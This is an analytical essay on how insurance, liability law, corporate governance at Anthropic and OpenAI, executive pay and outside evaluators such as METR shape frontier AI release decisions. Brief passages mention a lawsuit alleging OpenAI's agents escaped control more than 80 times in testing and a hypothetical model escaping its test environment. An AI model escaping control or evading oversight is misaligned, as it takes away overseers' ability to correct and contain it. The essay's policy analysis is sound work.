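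Trout expected the judgement-proof problem to be the main reason for AI companies to carry insurance, but he concluded that other problems were bigger after considering whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the developers. It would not bankrupt Google or Microsoft, though it might have bankrupted Anthropic or OpenAI when he wrote. Both have since become far more valuable, which strengthens his conclusion for a loss of that size. However, he chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it. Some AI catastrophes would cost hundreds of times more, and every developer is judgement-proof against a loss of $5 trillion.

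Trout emphasises competition more than any other distortion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion liability costs a company $20 million on average. Permanently losing 5 per cent of its profits to rivals, as in the earlier example of a delay, would cost it $60 billion, or 3,000 times as much. Unprofitable start-ups have another reason to neglect rare liabilities, because they are more likely to fail by falling behind than by losing a lawsuit. Trout's intuition, which the arithmetic supports, is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

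An insurer that covers several competing developers doesn't care which of them wins, so it can demand the same precautions from all of them without putting any at a disadvantage to the others.

### The case for making insurance compulsory

Developers have little reason to buy insurance for losses they would never have to pay in full, and insurers do not want to sell it. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring only the few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. Policies could not exclude biological and chemical weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would share the parent's interest in launching.

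He contrasts this with a law that would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and exclude catastrophes wherever they legally could.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that they would probably refuse to sell cover above about $500 million. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

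The premium alone would hardly affect a release decision. At a rate of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Even if waiting saved a company that full amount, its break-even probability would fall only from 1.67 to 1.65 per cent. An insurer would have far more influence if the law required developers to have cover before launching, because the insurer could then insist on better tests or security. Cyber insurers already set such conditions, refusing to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password.

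Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can judge how dangerous a particular AI company is, because cyber insurers have struggled with a similar task. Trout replies that insurers can still use rough measures, such as how widely a company deploys its models, and that a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, could borrow their engineers. This would give the insurer expertise but not independence. If three rivals owned the insurer that had to approve their launches, each might be lenient with the others in return for the same treatment. They might also set strict conditions to keep newcomers out.

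### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for compulsory catastrophe insurance. In the 1950s, companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers offered only $60 million of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065. The current layers are:

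| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all the large reactors, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Beyond the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay the second layer in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor. In a serious accident they give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In return, nobody can sue them for more than the cap.

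The second layer does little to punish the owner at fault. A company whose reactor melts down pays the same $166 million per reactor as a careful company, about 1 per cent of the total. Losing the reactor may give it a stronger reason to be careful. But sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to watch the others.

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts its premiums based on what they find. These measures did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, but the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation so badly that plant owners began policing one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. A mutual insurer that covers the plants' own property now requires membership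 in the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. According to Trout, the institute once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by giving damaging information to the government regulator.

That regulator can shut a plant down, so the industry's later record cannot be credited to insurance alone. A similar arrangement for AI would probably be weaker without a licensing authority.

The cap also leaves most of the damage from a large accident uncovered. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would total 7.9 trillion yen, then roughly $70 billion, or more than four times the American cap. Japan had no cap, but the plant's owner could not pay that much, and the state had to support it. A cap therefore matters less when the company would run out of money anyway. For AI companies worth over $1 trillion, a $16 billion cap would remove liability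 for losses they could afford, and so raise their break-even probability.

Economists disagree about how much reactor owners gain from the cap on their liability for nuclear accidents. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year after 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and got $2.3 million. If estimates differ almost tenfold for a technology with decades of operating records, estimates for AI will probably differ by more.

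CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers, but introduce it in stages. First, the government would build a database of AI incidents to give insurers the data they need to set prices. If only five companies shared the second layer, the one at fault would pay a fifth of it, compared with about 1 per cent in the nuclear scheme. The shared layer would therefore be a stronger incentive, provided lawmakers set the contributions high enough to matter to such rich companies.

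### Bonds and risk taxes

A company can post a bond before a launch by setting money aside or buying a guarantee from a financial firm, and it loses the bond if a specified harm occurs. A $20 billion bond paid from the company's own cash doesn't increase the most it can lose, because that cash is already part of its equity. It only ensures that the money remains available to victims. Bonds can have a large effect on weaker companies. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that after Texas began requiring bonds from oil and gas producers, many small producers left the industry and environmental damage fell.

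A bond does more to discourage a rich company if the company forfeits it after an event much more likely than a catastrophe. For example, a 10 per cent chance of forfeiting $20 billion because a model escaped from its test environment would make the launch worth $2 billion less and lower the break-even probability from 1.7 to 1.5 per cent. Lawmakers could set the amount and the trigger without knowing the chance of catastrophe, but then they could not tell whether the bond was large enough.

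Investors set the price of a catastrophe bond. They lend money, usually at a high interest rate, and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used such bonds for earthquake cover. If an AI company issued one, the money investors lost would have to go to victims, because otherwise the company would profit from a disaster it caused.

Investors in earthquake bonds rely on models built from geological records. Investors in AI bonds would have to guess the risk, and would want extra interest for the uncertainty. If they demanded 8 percentage points more than a safe rate, they might think the yearly chance of disaster was 6 per cent, or they might think it was 1 per cent but that their estimate could be badly wrong. A sudden rise in the interest rate after a company announced a new model would still be a useful warning. But the rate, like share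 prices, would reveal little about the danger of extinction.

A risk tax would charge a company for the danger it creates, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, the tax would be 0.5 per cent of $3.8 trillion, or $19 billion, the same amount the company would expect to pay under Weil's scheme. The tax would cover dangers that give no warning, and the company could not avoid it by going bankrupt later. But the government would have to choose the probability, and guesses from 0.01 to 1 per cent would give taxes from $380 million to $38 billion.

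Trout suggests that the government could insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge premiums that worked like a tax on risk. He admits that governments are bad at setting premiums according to risk, and that both Price-Anderson and the federal terrorism insurance programme charged roughly flat rates. A flat tax on each large model might discourage some launches, but it would not reward a company for making a model safer.

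### Insurance and lawsuits in late 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some insurers now sell special AI policies, but these can exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, a category that includes every frontier model.

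According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic told investors that its insurance might be inadequate. It warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for AI risks. By then, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors five times that amount to settle a copyright case. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to EconoFact, but under this kind of self-insurance no outsider would have a reason to demand precautions.

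California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and competed unfairly, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants the court to stop such conduct and award damages (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

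A court order to take precautions could avoid the judgement-proof problem, because a company has to obey it before any disaster happens, however small its assets. The judge would have to find the present danger unreasonable, but would not have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. If California wins, other developers would have reason to tighten their own controls.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and the return of profits. At the maximum penalty, it would take 2 million violations for the penalties alone to cancel the $20 billion gain from the early launch in the example.

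US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under product liability rules. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products, provided the developers published enough about how their models work. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

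The European Union has gone further with a product liability directive, adopted in 2024, that lets people claim compensation for injury or property damage from defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants generally have to show that the product was defective and caused their loss, though courts can presume this in technically difficult cases. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance, so compensation for a very large disaster would still depend on what the company could pay.

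## Boards, trusts and voting control

Lawsuits and insurance affect a launch only if they change what someone inside the company decides. An internal check works best when the people responsible for it have the power to stop a launch, know enough about the model to judge it, lose little by saying no and can keep their positions afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual governance structures that meet some of these conditions.

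### A duty that permits delay

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The duty protects directors who hold a model back. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term.

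The duty does much less to restrain directors who want to launch. Under Delaware law, they fulfil it if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that some person of sound judgement could approve. When informed guesses about a danger differ a hundredfold, almost any launch could pass that test. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by an attacker who used the model cannot sue for breach of the duty.

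### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describe five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9 per cent in total on general matters | Yes |
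| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's trust appoints four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The founders' votes normally decide who gets the other three seats. Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out directors for delaying or launching a model.

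Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need the support of two other founders. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes the share back 450 days later without paying for it.

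Investors cannot outvote the founders, but they can lower the value of the founders' shares by selling their own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

### How the trust could stop a launch

The trust can influence a launch only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees elect directors, who oversee the executives who normally make release decisions. Four of the seven directors could vote to order a delay. Since a company's board normally appoints its chief executive, they could probably also replace him if he refused. The trust itself cannot replace him, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After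 OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

For part of 2026, directors elected by the trust were not a majority of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from 7 October, pointed out that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines over a model, the charter then in force would have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

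### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares seem partly intended for this, since Popular AI says they carry votes on "specified protections". On this reading, founders and employees could together change the rules that give the trust its power, but would not vote each time the board delayed a model.

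The threat could still affect a release decision. If the trust's directors blocked an important launch and the founders wanted to go ahead, the founders would have to persuade the staff to weaken the trust. Many employees own shares and would gain from the launch, but many also joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety. Their vote would protect the trust only if enough of them valued the trust's independence more than the launch.

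Investors used to be the greater threat to the trust. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis by loops on LessWrong, an earlier charter allowed changes to the trust if enough shareholders and at least 75 per cent of the board agreed. Any two directors on a five-member board could therefore block a change. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. By October, loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

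One participant in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust or the staff, because otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors sometimes accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high. The second view now looks stronger, since both companies own mainly non-voting shares. But if Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, the people who can overrule the trust still have money at stake.

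### Is the trust a safety body?

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds largely support his view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. All four trustees are used to weighty decisions, but none is best known for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an early trustee who was best known for such research, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

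The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how to judge a product from incomplete trials, which is useful here, but both men have to rely on Anthropic's staff for evidence about its models.

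The trust does have some safety functions. It approves some Risk Reports and receives notice before the company takes certain major actions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described this right to notice when the trust was new, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of such an action. Notice would let the trust's directors object in time, but the examples do not include a general release.

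Mowshowitz's description therefore fits the trust as it is now, though the trustees could change that without amending any rule, by electing a safety researcher to the board or choosing one for their own empty seat. They have no financial stake in a launch. They elect one another to one-year terms, which protects them from investors but also lets them drop a colleague who objects too often. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

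### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the more direct power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has been able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company since the restructuring in October 2025. As a condition of the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general also required those directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than Anthropic's duty, which lets directors weigh safety against profit.

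Normally, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. There is no public sign that it has ever done so, including when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

An unused veto may still lead managers to hold back a model that they expect the committee to reject. But outsiders cannot distinguish this committee from one that would never object. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard to know how well such a company was governed because it had to publish so little.

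The foundation also loses money when a delay lowers the company's value. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at March's valuation of $852 billion. A delay that cut the valuation by 5 per cent would cost it $11 billion that it could have spent on charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Aprill thinks it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board without a vote, so both have more distance from the business than their colleagues.

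The agreements behind these powers may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreements.

### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with its members. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and investors could not vote to stop them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

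OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not prevent staff from leaving in response. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The crisis also put at risk a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

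An independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous launch. Many employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board explained itself so badly. A six-week launch delay would probably provoke much less resistance than the sudden removal of a popular chief executive.

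OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that people without votes can defeat those who have them, if they can take the company's value elsewhere. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured customers and investors at the time that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Staff pressure can also favour caution. Researchers who threatened to leave over a reckless launch would have the same kind of power as OpenAI's employees had.

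The board also lacked the information it would have needed to stop a release. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### Google and Meta

Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a trust or foundation above its board, and the founders of both hold shares with extra votes. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half at Alphabet. Zuckerberg can therefore decide on his own who sits on Meta's board, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei needs the support of other founders and cannot choose the majority of his company's board.

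Outside shareholders who worry about safety have little influence at such a company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Investors readily accept this lack of influence. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

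Directors of an ordinary company may also lawfully delay a product if they think this is good for the business in the long run. Delaware's courts expect them to monitor the most serious dangers. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the crashes of its 737 MAX for $237.5 million, but their insurers paid. These rules encourage a board to ask about safety, but leave it free to launch after it has done so.

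A conventional company's size may restrain it more than its board does. If an early launch gains $20 billion, a company worth $4 trillion breaks even at a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything, while one worth $1.2 trillion breaks even at 1.7 per cent. A diversified company can also wait more easily, because it has other income.

### A risk officer with a veto

Companies could also give one senior person the power to block a launch. Banks have the most experience with such officers. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored American banks on how independent and powerful their risk managers were, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*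 (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

Both results are correlations, and cautious banks may be more willing to appoint strong risk officers. A bank's risk officer has records of thousands of earlier loans, while a risk officer at an AI company would often have to block a launch without any estimate of the danger.

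An AI company's risk officer would be better protected if independent directors alone could remove her or set her pay. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 and later told Parliament that he had warned that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS, which needed a rescue in 2008, denied that his warnings were the reason he left.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already shares release decisions with the chief executive. But the first two people in the role, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders with large shareholdings, so neither had the financial independence that makes a veto useful.

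An officer without such a stake might become too cautious, as drug regulators sometimes have. A board could limit this by letting a majority of its independent directors override her veto if they explain why in writing. Directors who did so would share the blame if the launch went wrong, so they would have reason to read her objections carefully.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors report to the board on whether a company follows its own rules. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that internal auditors could tell directors whether a developer's risk management works in practice. For example, an auditor could compare a model's safety report with the original test results, or find out whether managers had shortened a test after learning the launch date.

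*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with more competent and independent internal auditors. That is encouraging, but most of the misconduct concerned money, where the rules are clear. Even if an auditor can establish that an AI company ran every test its policy required, she cannot easily establish that a model which passed them is safe enough.

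### Protection for whistleblowers

Directors may also learn about a danger from employees who go around their managers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. The comparison suggests that such rewards matter, although health care also differs from other industries in many other ways.

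Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI company employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies when they report a reasonable belief that their company's activities create a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. The law doesn't offer a reward for reporting like the one in health care.

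The law is more useful to an employee who has seen a hidden test result than to one who thinks the company is taking too much risk. A researcher who believes a launch carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster cannot know whether a court would call that danger specific and substantial. Jacob Coxon had not seen Anthropic cut corners when he left, so he had little to report except his own judgement.

Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum summary of a critical essay, repeats the allegation that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. A ban on such clauses would let former employees speak without having to prove that the company broke the law.

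### Deferred and recoverable pay

A company can hold back an executive's bonus for several years and cancel it if her decision turns out badly. Suppose she earns a $10 million bonus for a launch, and the company holds it for seven years. If any serious incident caused by the launch in that time cancels the bonus, and the chance of one is 20 per cent, she loses $2 million on average. If only a catastrophe cancels it, and the chance of one is 1 per cent, she loses $100,000 on average. Deferral therefore discourages fairly common accidents much more than rare catastrophes.

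Evidence from banks offers some support for deferring pay. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that banks had a lower risk of default and performed better in the crisis when their chief executives held more pensions and deferred pay relative to their shares. Executives could lose these pensions and deferred pay if the bank failed. But longer delays are not always better. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), very strict deferral rules backfire because they make it more expensive for a bank to reward careful risk management.

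A clawback lets a company recover money it has already paid. Companies listed on Nasdaq, including Anthropic, must be able to recover bonuses based on incorrect accounts, but the rule does not cover unsafe products. Research on clawbacks also gives reason for caution. Chan and colleagues (2012) found that companies corrected their published accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. They later found (2015) that managers manipulated their accounts less but changed real spending more, for instance by cutting research to meet a profit target, and that the total amount of manipulation did not fall.

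Neither method would have much effect on a founder with $20 billion in shares, but a limit on selling them would affect more of her wealth. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, before the two investment banks collapsed. If AI executives had to keep most of their shares for several years after each major launch, they could not cash in before its problems appeared. They would also have less reason to rush out a model to raise the share price briefly. But holding shares for longer would not make them take account of harm to outsiders that never reduced the company's value.

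### When the target replaces safety

Safety bonuses can reward the wrong thing. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Managers were on board that day partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that had cost a worker time off. The rig's owner, Transocean, later called 2010 its best year for safety because its overall accident figures had improved, and it paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis. The company had measured common injuries, which are a poor guide to the chance of a blowout. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

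Safety bonuses can also be too small to matter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year cut by about half, to $5.2 million, after serious security failures. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent to $79.1 million, mostly because of his shares.

An AI company that paid bonuses for having few recorded incidents would give its staff a reason to record fewer. If it rewarded a high refusal rate on a known set of dangerous requests, engineers could train the model on similar requests and raise the score without making the model much harder to misuse. A company could instead pay people for finding serious flaws before a launch. That would encourage them to look for flaws, though they might also exaggerate small ones. Any of these targets would be harder to manipulate if the people who set the tests did not report to the executives whose bonuses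 depended on the results.

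## Outside evaluators, statutes and common limits on pace

Outside evaluators do not depend on a company's executives for their bonuses. How much they can do about a dangerous model depends on whether they can see the company's evidence, publish their conclusions, and stop the company from training, using or releasing the model. American bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks, can see a bank's records, and their agencies have considerable power to stop its activities, but they keep most of their findings confidential. In 2026, outsiders gained considerable power to see AI companies' evidence and publish their conclusions, but very little power to stop the companies from training, using or releasing a model.

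### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. Neither company needed its rivals' agreement to do this.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to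 them without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. It can therefore see the material but has no further power, since Anthropic could keep an unwelcome finding private.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds model architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Architecture can affect safety, since a new design could make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi welcomes the evaluators but thinks their access falls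 somewhat short of the employee-like access that was promised.

### METR's November report

On 5 November, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the investigation had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them.

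Their main measure was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

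METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Employees can answer sincerely even if the company as a whole has sped up far less. If AI makes half the work in a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes only 1.85 times as fast.

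The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Access to Anthropic's unreleased models improved METR's estimate. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included these newer models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as accepting that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

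METR could not make Anthropic slow down. Its report could affect a release only if investors, customers, employees or lawmakers acted on it.

### Who pays the evaluators and who can send them away

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

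METR still needs a company's permission to do this kind of work. Anthropic gave the evaluators access voluntarily, so it could end that access or gradually share less with them. An evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften a harsh verdict.

METR has not obviously done so. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR complained, among other things, that a staff survey was too small and crude to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One case cannot show what would happen if METR criticised a model just before an important launch.

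Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants then polluted less. Judgements about an AI model are harder to recheck than smoke readings, but AI companies could adopt the central fund and random assignment before the science of testing improves.

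The number of evaluators also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell's firm gains when companies buy more testing, but his comparison with banks is fair.

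### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- technical controls, including monitoring of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
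- an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The external auditor gets some access to information, but nobody outside the company can stop a release. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no common auditor or test method, and companies that ignore it face no penalty.

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The clearest step since then is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which Anthropic had promised 17 days before the accord. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee. The accord may therefore have more effect on companies that had taken fewer such steps, although those companies could choose an undemanding auditor.

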